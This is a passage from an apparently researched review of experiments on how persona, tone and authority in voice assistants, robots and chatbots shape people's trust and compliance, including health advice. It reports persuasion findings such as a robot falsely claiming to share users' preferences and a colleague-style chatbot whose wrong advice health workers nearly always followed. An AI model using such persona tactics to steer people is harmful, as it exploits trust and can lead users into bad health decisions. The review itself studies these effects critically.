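Zhong and Ma's study is the cleanest evidence here about expertise, because voice and advice stayed fixed while the title changed. But a doctor's title also carries status. Zhong and Ma note that patients in China rarely challenge doctors, so the ratings may partly reflect habits of obedience. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were testing, since everyone met both characters. The results are also limited to ratings. Participants followed the assistant's instructions for a chest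 exercise, but Zhong and Ma didn't report whether anyone followed Doctor Li more readily. They suggest presenting health assistants as doctors, nurses or fitness coaches, but of these they tested only the doctor.

### Caring words and commanding words

Zhong and Ma also varied the assistant's manner. Half of the participants heard formal answers, and half heard a sociable version with small talk and encouragement. Participants rated the sociable version higher for ability (4.20 against 3.83) and integrity (4.26 against 3.90). The difference was largest among people who never used digital devices, who rated the formal assistant 3.25 for ability and the sociable one 4.00. The difference nearly disappeared among daily users.

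Zhong and Ma found that a warmer manner made an assistant seem more competent and principled. Trust researchers distinguish ability and integrity from benevolence, which is wanting to do someone good. Zhong and Ma's questionnaire left out benevolence, so it didn't measure whether listeners thought the assistant cared about them. The two assistants' wording also differed in more than warmth. The formal one said that lamb and chestnuts don't go together, a traditional belief about diet. The sociable one also told listeners not to eat them together, and elsewhere it gave extra facts about nutrition. Listeners may have rated it as more able because it told them more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of care from that of expertise.

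Experiments on conversational AI more broadly suggest that warm wording has little effect on trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no significant effect of warmth on trust, and *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found trust only 0.22 points lower when an agent's wording was pessimistic rather than optimistic.

A parent persona may also give orders. *Assertive or submissive?*, by Koch, Foehr and colleagues, compared assertive and submissive wording in an invented voice assistant. In the first experiment, 199 German speakers ordered a pizza through the assistant and rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale. The assertive version scored 4.56 and the submissive one 5.31. In the second, 381 people listened to a woman using the assistant either to order a pizza or to get a healthy workout. For the workout, the assertive version scored 4.81 and the submissive one 5.43, although Koch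 and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer an assertive assistant when the matter was personally important to them.

That was a weak test of the prediction, because participants didn't find the workout more relevant to themselves than the pizza. The label "submissive" is also slightly misleading, because participants rated that version close to the middle of a scale from submissive to dominant. The experiments therefore mostly compared a dominant assistant with an ordinary one. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to compliance, since many people resent a coach but still do the exercises. Koch and colleagues suggest that people may want a more dominant assistant when the stakes are high, as with a doctor.

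In *Context-Dependent Use of Authority and Empathy in Lifestyle Advices*, Herder and Herden (2023) compared authoritative and empathic phrasing in a voice assistant that gave recommendations in three areas of lifestyle. They concluded that it is close to impossible to isolate a general effect, because so much depends on the person and the situation. Zhang and colleagues' finding that a friendly voice helped in shopping but hurt in question-answering also suggests that the effect depends on the situation.

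Tone can also make the same words sound like an order. In *Listen to Your Mother* (2019), the psychologists Netta Weinstein and Silke Paulmann and their colleagues played recordings of mothers to about 1,000 adolescents aged 14 and 15. The mothers spoke the same sentences about schoolwork in a controlling, neutral or supportive tone, and the adolescents said how they would react if their own mothers spoke to them that way. They expected to react worst to the controlling tone and best to the supportive one. These were only predictions, and teenagers may be especially sensitive to parental authority because they live under it. Still, if they react badly to a controlling tone from their own mothers, designers have little reason to expect adults to welcome it from an app.

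### Age, gender and the default female voice

Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, asked 335 people to imagine checking product reviews through a voice assistant. Each person heard one type of synthetic voice, male or female, in its twenties or forties, with a positive, neutral or negative tone. The researchers kept the loudness equal.

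Positive and neutral tones were more persuasive than negative ones. Listeners also rated the middle-aged female voice as less persuasive than both the middle-aged male voice and the younger female voice, by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small difference. In their comments, some described the middle-aged men as knowledgeable and experienced, and a few described the younger women as soothing. Apparent expertise may have helped the middle-aged male voice, and apparent warmth the younger female voice, but only a minority of listeners gave these explanations, and they gave them afterwards.

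This is awkward for anyone designing a motherly assistant, because most people would probably give a mother or an experienced nurse a middle-aged woman's voice. But the reviews were about products like dishwasher soap, and people may listen differently to a reminder to take medicine. The voice's age and gender also affected how likely people said they were to buy only indirectly, through ratings of persuasiveness that the same people gave in the same survey.

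Critics have long objected to companies giving assistants female voices by default. The 2019 UNESCO report *I'd Blush if I Could*, named after a reply Apple's Siri used to give to a sexist insult, argued that obliging female assistants reinforce the idea that women are eager to please and always available to help. In this view, a company relies on an expectation that women will nurture and serve, and strengthens it each time someone gives the assistant an order.

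Zhong and Ma made both of their characters women after reading that users find female voices amiable and gentle, so Doctor Li had both a doctor's title and a voice associated with kindness. Xiao Li had the same voice, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it leaves open whether a gruff male Doctor Li would have gained as much from the title. Voorveld and Araujo chose the name Charlie because both men and women use it, but they gave Charlie a female synthetic voice.

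Nurturing and service have opposite implications for deference, because a mother can give a young child orders, while a servant takes them. Zhong and Ma cite research suggesting that Chinese users want to be the "boss" of their smart devices, and Koch and colleagues' participants were happier when the assistant didn't take charge. A female voice might therefore make the man feel looked after and also encourage him to treat Clara as staff. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, because none of them measured whether adults comply more with a woman's voice when it is used to care for them.

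### More expressive voices

Many of these results come from voices that now sound dated. Zhong and Ma recorded their voices with a web browser's read-aloud function. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (Székely, Miniota and Hejná, 2025) describes how newer speech systems make realistic and expressive conversation possible. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which users found voices made with generative AI more natural than traditional synthetic speech.

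If the actor's voice swayed people in the Leiden quiz because it sounded human, an ordinary assistant with a lifelike voice may now have the same advantage without a persona. But people are now used to lifelike machine voices, and that familiarity may weaken that advantage, as Heyselaar suggested for desktop computers.

Listeners may not hear the character a designer intended, even when the speech sounds more natural. Hackney and colleagues adapted four artificial voices from recordings of real people, an introvert and an extrovert of each gender, and played them to 388 participants. Listeners could tell the female voices apart by personality but could not do so consistently with the male ones. If a company wants Clara to sound calm and firm, some customers may hear her as cold instead.

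An expressive system can also change its tone during a conversation. It could soothe the man when he sounds anxious and turn firm when he refuses his tablets, as a parent might with a child. Zhang et al. and Hackney et al. used fixed recordings and gave their voices no caretaker role, so we can't predict from their results how he would respond. To find out, researchers would need to vary Clara's tone and title separately.

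## Whether robots in nurse or supervisor roles get more compliance

In the most direct test, a robot supervisor got less compliance than a robot assistant, although people usually give more weight to someone in charge. Other experiments have found that serious or commanding robots can be effective, but they measured different things, and hardly any gave a robot the role of a carer.

### A robot in charge and a robot that helps

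In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) tested 32 people with Pepper, a humanoid robot about as tall as a seven-year-old. For half of the participants, Pepper ran the experiment and invited them into a room with no other human present. For the other half, Saunderson ran the experiment and told them that Pepper was there to help.

The memory and attention tasks were hard enough that people might want advice. Participants gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured Pepper's influence by comparing the two answers. By that measure, Pepper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women when it acted as a helper, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*. When it was in charge, it was about 45% persuasive with women and 25% with men. With only 16 people in each role,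 the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance.

The experiment tested both formal and real authority. In a University of Toronto Engineering article, Saunderson gives a boss, a teacher and a parent as examples of people with formal authority. Pepper had formal authority only when it ran the experiment. To test real authority, the researchers gave Pepper control over money. Every participant did the tasks twice, once when Pepper offered money for right answers and once when it imposed a fine for wrong ones.

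Pepper was more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it used fines. Saunderson and Nejat explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. If participants considered Pepper's suggestion safer than their own guess, they would take it to secure a reward but be more willing to keep their own guess when they faced a fine. However, according to the university's account, every participant was offered rewards first. If so, Pepper may also have been less persuasive with fines because participants were tired or less impressed by it by then.

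Saunderson and Nejat suggest that participants may have resisted a robot in charge because they doubted its legitimacy, saw its behaviour as dominant, or felt that it threatened their autonomy. Saunderson argues that people accept an authority when they feel they share its goals and trust it to achieve them, and most participants had probably never met a social robot before. Some called Pepper "inhuman" and "creepy" when it was in charge, according to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*.

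The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but each would need a different remedy. If people doubt the robot's legitimacy, a hospital could have a human nurse introduce it and explain what it is allowed to do. If its manner is too dominant, gentler wording might be enough. If people feel it threatens their autonomy, the robot could keep its role and manner but let people refuse easily.

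A simpler explanation is that Pepper may have been more persuasive as a helper partly because a human introduced it. People who met Pepper in charge walked into a room with nobody to explain what was going on. Saunderson, watching by camera, saw most of them look uncomfortable for half a minute to two minutes. Even so, Popular Science reports that by the end most of these participants were changing their answers to follow Pepper's hints.

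### Serious robots and playful ones

Two older experiments suggest that a robot can get more compliance by sounding serious. In one from 2002, Goetz and Kiesler found that people complied more with a "serious, caring" robot than with a playful one on a task that took effort. A designer of caretaker personas would want to separate seriousness from caring, because a robot could have either quality without the other. A robot that acts like a strict supervisor, for example, could be serious without being caring.

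Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003), in *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation*, then tested whether the task affects which manner works better. A robot led people through some exercises and asked them to continue on their own. They continued for an average of 53 seconds when the robot was serious and 25 seconds when it was playful. When the task was to invent recipes from flavoured jellybeans, people did more for the playful robot.

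These results are compatible with Saunderson and Nejat's, because a robot can be serious without being in charge, and Pepper could have been serious as a helper. Participants rated the serious exercise robot as smarter and the playful one as slightly more obnoxious, so they may have exercised longer with the serious robot because they respected it more or because it annoyed them less.

### More compliance with less perceived authority

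In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues wanted a robot to command respect without a title, a harsh manner or a human to vouch for it. They first interviewed 11 researchers who secretly operate robots in experiments, a method called "Wizard of Oz". These operators try to keep a robot's behaviour simple and regular so that nobody suspects a human is controlling it. Chang and colleagues did the reverse because they thought people might obey a robot that seemed unusually capable or human-controlled.

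In an online experiment published in 2025, 942 people in Taiwan watched videos of the robot Pepper guiding a museum visitor and imagined being that visitor. In the plain version, Pepper gave brief answers at a steady pace. In the other, it chatted freely, paused for varying lengths of time, moved unevenly, and commented on what the visitor was doing while its back was to the visitor. Pepper then made four requests, including that the visitor walk with it to its charger and listen to an advertisement.

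On average, people agreed to 3.53 of the four requests from the chatty Pepper and 3.42 from the plain one (p = 0.047). But they sensed less authority in the room with the chatty Pepper, rating it 3.87 out of 7 against 4.09 for the plain one. (The paper's counts for the individual requests imply slightly higher averages, 3.66 and 3.54, though the gap is about the same.)

Authority still seemed to matter, because people who sensed more of it agreed to more requests. The chatty Pepper came across as having less authority, but its conversation most likely more than made up for that. Several people found the plain robot cold or rigid, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the chatty one may have seemed more like a peer, which would fit Saunderson and Nejat's result. Chang and colleagues also suggest that people who rated the "authority in the room" may have been thinking of the museum.

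The effect was tiny, about one extra request accepted for every nine people, and agreeing required very little of participants. Those who said yes watched a 30-second video of the visitor complying, while those who said no watched a 4-second refusal. Even agreeing to donate 1,000 yen took no money from them. Many said that they agreed because the requests were reasonable, and that they were free to refuse regardless of the robot's authority.

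### Obedience to robot experimenters

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, tested whether a robot could keep people at a task they wanted to quit. They modeled the study on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. In the much gentler Canadian version, participants changed the endings of file names from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes, after the researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked.

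When a participant tried to stop, the experimenter answered with increasingly firm prods, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue." The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall robot with a childlike voice, for the rest. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by two of the researchers, reports that 86% of participants with the human experimenter obeyed to the end, compared with 46% of those with the robot.

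Nearly half of the participants obeyed Nao, a small robot. The experiment had no version in which Nao was only a helper, so it doesn't show that being in charge made the robot more effective. A helper that said "I'd be grateful if you could do a few more" might have kept just as many people working.

It also doesn't show deference. People argued with Nao and offered it compromises, and some carried on even though they suspected it was broken. They did what it asked while still thinking it was wrong, whereas Saunderson and Nejat measured whether people changed their answers. A robot supervisor could therefore be good at keeping people at a chore without being good at changing their minds.

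It is also unclear whether participants were obeying the robot or a person. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers as saying that people may shift the authority from the robot to a person. Here, that person could have been the researcher who recruited them and introduced the robot. According to Vice's *A robot made me do it*, about three-quarters of participants considered the robot a legitimate authority, but some realised that a human was controlling it from another room.

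In a follow-up series, *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) again found that about half of participants kept going with a tedious task after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers varied the robot's body and whether it seemed to act on its own, and found no effect of either on obedience. They suggest that the robot's perceived status as an authority may matter more. This would count against Saunderson and Nejat's advice to avoid authority, but it describes a correlation, and people already inclined to obey may have been more willing to see the robot as an authority.

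A general weakness of obedience experiments is that people come to a laboratory expecting to do as they are told. Making the request after the experiment appears to be over can reduce this problem. *A Matter of Height* (2025) told participants that they had finished, and while they waited for their credits, a robot rolled in with a tablet that invited them to answer a 300-question survey. Nobody had told them that answering was part of their job, and the study measured compliance by the number of questions they agreed to answer.

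### Health advice for older adults

*I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults* (Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment closer to Nurse Clara's situation. An actor playing a pharmacy dispenser gave 30 people aged 60 to 80 two boxes of pretend supplements and told them that the robot Nao was acting as a professional health adviser. Nao answered everyone's questions about the two supplements, and for half of the participants it also recommended a third, based on symptoms they had reported.

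Both groups had moderate trust in the robot's advice about supplements before and after the conversation. The 15 people who heard the recommendation tended to agree that they would have taken the third supplement if it were real, and few said the advice made them uncomfortable. Their willingness to take it was only a stated intention, since the researchers had told everyone not to swallow anything.

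People were warier about prescription medicines, which Nao never discussed. Among those who heard only information, trust in a robot's advice on medicines fell from 4.47 to 3.53 out of 7 after the session. In the group given a recommendation, it fell by about half a point, which was not statistically significant. The two falls did not differ significantly (p = 0.50), so the data don't support Giorgi and colleagues' conclusion that making a recommendation helped to protect trust.

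Every participant met a robot titled "adviser," so the experiment can't show what effect the title had. The robot's recommendations also matched participants' symptoms, so it's unclear whether anyone would have noticed a bad one.

In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), 35 Germans with an average age of 78 talked to a human and to a small humanoid robot, whose replies an operator chose from a script. Their overall stress didn't differ significantly, and their heart rates were slightly lower with the robot. The results suggest that a robot could ask patients routine health questions without upsetting them, but the study didn't measure whether anyone would do what the robot said.

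People can be comfortable with a robot and obey it without wanting it. Goldie Nejat told Popular Science that older adults often follow all of a robot's requests and say they enjoyed the session, but then add that "the robot's not for me". Nejat suspects that accepting the robot would mean admitting they can no longer manage alone. If so, a company could record full compliance from people who felt insulted by the product.

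### Reactance to machines

Reactance can make an order backfire. Suppose a woman is putting on her shoes for a walk when a care robot tells her to get some exercise. The advice is good and she already agrees with it, but because of the order, going now would feel like giving in. She may feel annoyed, think of reasons why the robot is wrong, and sit down again to prove that she can.

Researchers usually measure reactance with questionnaires, which can detect resentment even in people who comply. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) draws on the work of the communication scholars James Dillard and Lijiang Shen, who treat reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about a message. In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), Ghazali, Ham and colleagues had a robot with changeable faces try to persuade people during a game, and recorded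 the players' choices as well as their trust and reactance.

Persuasion by a machine doesn't always provoke much resistance. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), virtual four-legged animals tried to influence what people did about rubbish, feeding and smartphone use. Average reactance ranged from 1.81 to 2.88 on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the animals' ways of persuading. But few people would think a barking dog is claiming a right to command them, while a robot nurse who says "I need you to take these now" may well be.

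*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* points out that direct commands can seem controlling or condescending but are clear, because they have no polite phrases to hide what the speaker wants. The title of a 2017 conference paper, *Pardon the rude robot: Social cues diminish reactance to high controlling language*, suggests that a more sociable robot may cause less resentment when it gives such commands. A smile or a friendly tone might then allow a nurse persona to be bossier than a plain machine could be.

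Whether more compliance is good depends on the advice. Reactance protects people when a robot is wrong, so a designer who removes it also removes that protection. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* recommends that designers aim for trust, and hence compliance, that matches what a robot can do. By that standard, the lower influence of Saunderson and Nejat's robot experimenter isn't necessarily a failure, because people who resisted it would have been better off if its suggestions were worse than their own answers.

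Saunderson and Nejat's results don't establish that reactance was the cause. Saunderson suggested that men's stronger resistance might mean they felt threatened, but called this "a bit speculative". Someone can also reject an answer because they doubt it, without feeling resentment. And people may resent a robot without feeling that it controls them, so reactance is not a measure of the sense of agency.

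### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the robots asked people to do. Saunderson and Nejat's participants had to decide whether Pepper knew the answer better than they did, and putting the robot in charge gave them no reason to think its memory was good. People doing exercises or renaming files only had to decide whether to continue. A firm request can influence that decision without changing what they believe. A medication reminder can involve either decision. The man with the tablets may only need prompting to fetch them, but if the dose looks wrong, he has to judge whether Nurse Clara or the label is right.

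The stakes were low in all of these experiments, so they are weak evidence about serious medical decisions. Higher stakes might make people more eager for an authority to guide them or more suspicious of a machine. Giorgi and colleagues describe a study in which more than 90% of children in hospital with type 1 diabetes found it acceptable to take a robot's advice about blood glucose levels, but fewer would accept its advice on working out insulin doses. Adults may make a similar distinction.

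Legitimacy could explain why a robot in charge did fairly well in Cormier and colleagues' experiment and badly in Saunderson and Nejat's. In the first, the researchers introduced the robot and told participants they were helping the engineering department test it. In the second, participants found the robot on its own. Chang and colleagues describe an android built to look like a famous professor, which persuaded people to shred documents, but only if they knew of the professor's achievements and believed in the robot. In all three cases, people seem to have relied on what they knew about the humans behind the machine.

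People who accept a robot in one role may still reject some of what it does. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews mixed findings on robot authority. In one experiment, people who worked with both a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever had authority. Another found that people complied less with punishments from a robot and may not accept that a robot has the right to punish. The second finding could help explain why Pepper's fines worked less well than its rewards. It also suggests that a care home would have trouble using a robot to enforce its rules, even if residents were happy to have it remind them about lunch.

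Age may also matter, but the evidence doesn't allow a proper comparison. Saunderson and Nejat's participants were 18 to 41, and the two studies of health conversations with older adults didn't vary the robot's authority. An 80-year-old who grew up with stricter doctors might defer more to a robot in a white coat, but she might also have been talked down to more often and have less patience with it.

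Physical presence is another difference, though its effect seems to depend on the outcome measured. Kidd and Breazeal (2008) compared a robot weight-loss coach with a computer and a paper log, and people with the robot recorded their eating and exercise for nearly twice as long. But Geiskkovitch and colleagues found that the robot's body had no effect on obedience. A body may keep people interested for weeks without making them more obedient in a single session. Refusing a robot in the room is also more awkward than clicking "No" under a video, as Chang and colleagues' participants did.

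### Supervisors, experts and nurses

Saunderson and Nejat list nurses with teachers and guards as authoritative roles that robots might take, but they tested only the role of experimenter. A supervisor has the right to give instructions, and an employee may follow them while disagreeing. An expert gives people reason to believe a claim but has no right to command them. A nurse has some expertise and some authority on a ward, and people also expect her to act for the patient's good. The title "nurse" may also imply a licence, which some laws require of anyone who uses the title. An experiment with a robot supervisor therefore tests only some of the reasons people might comply with a robot nurse.

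*Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*, by Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, reports the experiment that comes closest to separating care from expertise. The researchers asked 90 people to turn their wrists repeatedly, an exercise for tennis elbow, and to stop whenever they wanted. The robot, Pepper, gave everyone the same instructions and encouragement during the exercise, and only the conversation beforehand differed.

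| What Pepper talked about first | Average wrist turns (maximum 30) |
|---|---|
| Neutral facts about itself, local transport and the weather | 15.1 |
| The physiotherapists who programmed it, and facts about tennis elbow | 19.5 |
| How the participant was feeling, with sympathetic replies | 24.9 |
| The participant's exercise preferences, which it always claimed to share | 25.3 |

A few sympathetic questions from Pepper raised the amount of exercise by about 65% over neutral conversation. Pepper's false claim to share people's preferences raised it by about as much. The conversation about expertise had no statistically significant effect, possibly because people already assumed that an exercise robot had expertise. But the difference between sympathy and expertise wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that a caring robot is more persuasive than an expert one.

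People didn't need to believe that the robot cared. Participants who heard the sympathetic conversation didn't rate Pepper significantly higher for goodwill than the others did. About half of those who heard sympathy or shared preferences found the behaviour not very genuine or not genuine at all, and how genuine people found it had no clear relation to how much they exercised. Saunderson had similarly found in an earlier experiment that statements such as "I'll be sad if you don't help me with this" worked better than appeals to the robot's accuracy, even though people knew that it had no feelings.

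These findings are more relevant to a nurse or parent persona than the obedience experiments are. People can argue with a robot that gives orders, as many did with Nao, but they may not notice that a kind question is influencing them. The few extra turns did no harm here because the participants had no wrist problems that limited their movement. The same question could lead someone with an injured wrist to do ten more turns than they should.

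Winkle and colleagues' sympathetic Pepper asked how people felt, but it wasn't quite a carer, because it didn't claim to be responsible for them or to know what was good for them, and they met it only once. None of these experiments compared a robot nurse with an otherwise identical robot that had no caring role, and none tested whether people would follow a robot nurse's wrong advice.

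## Chatbots presented as a friend, coach or authority

With a text chatbot, researchers can keep the advice the same and change only who seems to be giving it. Some have also deliberately included wrong advice, which the experiments with caring robots did not do. In one such experiment, health workers followed nearly all the wrong advice from a chatbot that sounded like a colleague and almost none from one that claimed to speak for the government.

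### One health chatbot in four versions

For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) worked with 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan, who had done the job for an average of 15 years. ASHAs are women who support mothers and newborns in their own communities, often with little training or supervision.

The researchers mocked up four versions of a WhatsApp chatbot. Info-Bot gave plain facts. ASHA-Bot cited what most ASHAs in the area did. ASHA-Friend-Bot told a short story about a fellow ASHA. Health-Dept-Bot displayed the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines. Asked when to give the tuberculosis vaccine, all four answered that it is due at birth, or within the first year if missed, but ASHA-Friend-Bot attributed this to "Radhika, an ASHA in your area". The researchers used fixed images because a live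 model might have worded its answers differently each time.

Each ASHA read four exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice. About half of the advice was wrong. Two exchanges covered clear matters, such as vaccination dates. The other two were ambiguous because the ASHAs' training gave an answer that was hard to carry out. In one, a mother wanted to give birth in a health facility but her family objected. The right advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop.

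Wadhwa and colleagues calculated trust from these yes-or-no decisions. Their main measure, "calibrated trust", is the same as D, the gap between following right advice and following wrong advice. They didn't time the decisions, so the evidence about speed comes only from interviews.

| Version | Clear: followed right advice | Clear: followed wrong advice | Ambiguous: followed right advice | Ambiguous: followed wrong advice |
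|---|---|---|---|---|
| Info-Bot | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| ASHA-Bot | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| ASHA-Friend-Bot | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health-Dept-Bot | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

D was above 80 points for the official version in both kinds of task, and about 30 for the neutral version. It was below zero for the friend version, so the ASHAs followed that version's wrong advice slightly more often than its right advice.

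In the interviews, one ASHA said that when the friend version confirmed something she did every day, "It was just a quick yes." Another already knew the right answer, but the official style made her slow down and compare, and she spotted the mistake. In ambiguous cases, some treated a colleague's story as evidence. One had never heard the chatbot's false rule about a missed vaccine, but she assumed it was new guidance because another ASHA had supposedly given the same advice.

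Less experienced ASHAs followed 97.4% of the friend version's advice, and more experienced ones were about 15% less trusting, but no difference by experience was statistically significant.

The percentages are based on few cases. They imply that ASHAs followed wrong advice from the official version 2 of the 25 times they saw it, and from the friend version 34 of 36 times. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. But the friend version's rise from 90% to 100% in ambiguous cases comes from only two refusals, so it is weak evidence that ambiguity made overreliance worse.

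The ASHAs also chose between versions in pairs. The friend version won 53 of its 61 comparisons and the official version won 11 of its 61, so an operator choosing by popularity would have picked the version with the worst D. The friend version's popularity might still have some value. One ASHA said she had stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and that she would learn faster from a chatbot that talked to her like the friend version. The tasks couldn't measure this benefit because the researchers supplied all the questions.

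### Other explanations for the health workers' choices

The friend version was also a peer, so the result doesn't by itself show that warmth lowers people's guard more than rank does. ASHAs usually ask a colleague before a supervisor, and this trust is normally sensible because colleagues know which advice a family will accept. Wadhwa and colleagues call this "situated trust" and argue that it becomes dangerous when a chatbot imitates a colleague without being accountable like one.

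ASHA-Bot's results support this explanation. The bot cited colleagues in a factual tone, without stories, and in ambiguous cases people followed 80% of its wrong advice, compared with 53% for the neutral version. Research on human speakers also suggests that peers can be influential. In *Peers are as persuasive as experts in reducing willingness to pay*, a recorded message about healthy eating worked about as well whether the narrator was a peer or a nutritionist.

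The versions also made different claims, even when they recommended the same thing. In the example of the reluctant family, the official version's wrong answer was that, under the guidelines, ASHAs should not insist, which an ASHA who remembered her training could recognise as false. The friend version's wrong answer was that a colleague had stopped counselling a family, which could easily be true. The official wording may therefore have helped mainly because it reminded ASHAs of rules they already knew, rather than because it carried more authority.

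Dislike of the health department is a less likely explanation. If the ASHAs had simply been resisting authority, they would have rejected the official version's correct advice too, but they followed about 90% of it.

If the official version worked as a reminder, it might not protect people without training. The man with the tablets has no guidelines to check Nurse Clara's advice against, so an official tone might only make him more obedient. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) gives some reason to worry. Participants in urban India compared transcripts from two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. Several expected a consultation to end in a prescription and thought advice to rest was no help. They described Max's language as doctor-like, and one found Verity less believable because it offered more options than a typical Indian doctor would.

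### Warmth without a role

Two experiments by another team tested a warm tone without giving the chatbot a role. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six were wrong. Half of the participants saw neutral answers, while the rest saw the same answers with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

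The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm (p = 0.03). This is the best evidence outside the ASHA study that friendliness can increase unwarranted deference. But warmth raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that result was not quite significant (p = 0.057). Warmth may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

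Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed to be a personal habit, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Accuracy did not fall significantly either, possibly because each question had three wrong options. Some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

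The same team's other experiment, *Personalized to Persuade*, suggests the opposite. Its 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for flood defences in an invented city, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. When the assistant didn't tailor its explanations to people's backgrounds, their confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale with the warm version than with the neutral one. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it, and warmth did not detectably change that share. The budget question had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether warmth led people to follow bad advice.

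Praise and emojis may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or made the assistant seem less competent. The neutral assistant may also have been warm enough, since participants rated it 4.49 out of 7 for warmth. That would fit the findings of *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026), which compared human and AI replies to 1,280 situations that people described on Reddit. The human replies varied with the situation, but three leading language models defaulted to a reassuring persona. An experiment that compares a "warm" chatbot with a "neutral" one may therefore be comparing two degrees of warmth.

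### Nurse, doctor and adviser labels

A professional title alone seems to do little to raise adults' trust in a chatbot. In an online experiment for *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults invented conversations in which a patient received health advice. They told each participant that the advice came from either a human nurse, an "AI nurse" with specialised medical training, or ChatGPT. Participants rated the human nurse's advice as the most credible. According to PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, they trusted the "AI nurse" no more than ChatGPT.

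The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source, and sometimes more. People found advice more credible when it matched common sense, especially when the patient had chest pain. But the surprising advice was accurate, so the experiment didn't test whether a nurse label would lead people to accept a mistake. Participants were also judging what someone else should do.

People who were sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other participants did. A company's nurse persona might therefore appeal most to people who avoid real nurses. They might get useful advice they would otherwise miss, but they would also be less likely to have a clinician to catch the chatbot's errors.

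A title can also make an adviser seem more authoritative without making the advice more convincing. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people received the same moral advice, attributed to either "ChatGPT" or a "moral advisor". Among those who followed advice that came with an argument, the moral adviser scored higher for authority (3.19 out of 6 against 2.79), but ChatGPT's advice scored higher for plausibility (4.31 against 3.79). Participants gave these ratings after making their decisions, so they may have been trying to justify them.

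Warmth and authority can also work together. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design of a culturally tailored* breast-screening chatbot, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) showed Black women in the United States, aged 40 to 74, an animated demonstration of a character called Ebony, who was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor and either direct or polite. Women trusted the polite doctor most and most intended to use that version to book a mammogram, though some found the persona patronising or stereotyped.

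Unlike the ASHA study, this experiment varied role and manner separately. It included no wrong advice, but a version that did could show whether people catch more mistakes from a friendly official or a stern colleague.

### What students want from a coach and a friend

People may not want a chatbot to take the role that would serve them best. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked 148 undergraduates to imagine messaging a chatbot about a personal problem. The students chose the qualities that mattered most in a "Coach/Counselor Bot" and in a "Friend/Companion Bot". They wanted both to listen, but they wanted the coach to be focused on goals, professional, reliable and safe, and the friend to be warm and funny and to help them understand their emotions.

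The students also ranked the two bots alongside an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT. Only a minority preferred the coach, whatever their level of trust in AI. Students who trusted AI more tended to prefer the friend, while those who trusted it less tended to prefer the ordinary assistant. If real users chose the same way, friend bots would tend to attract the people already most inclined to believe them.

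The survey measured students' preferences without giving them any advice, so it can't show whether they would have followed a friend's advice more readily than a coach's. An earlier experiment, *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles*, gave a scripted health chatbot different roles. It measured how close people felt to the chatbot and whether they intended to use it, but not whether they deferred to it.

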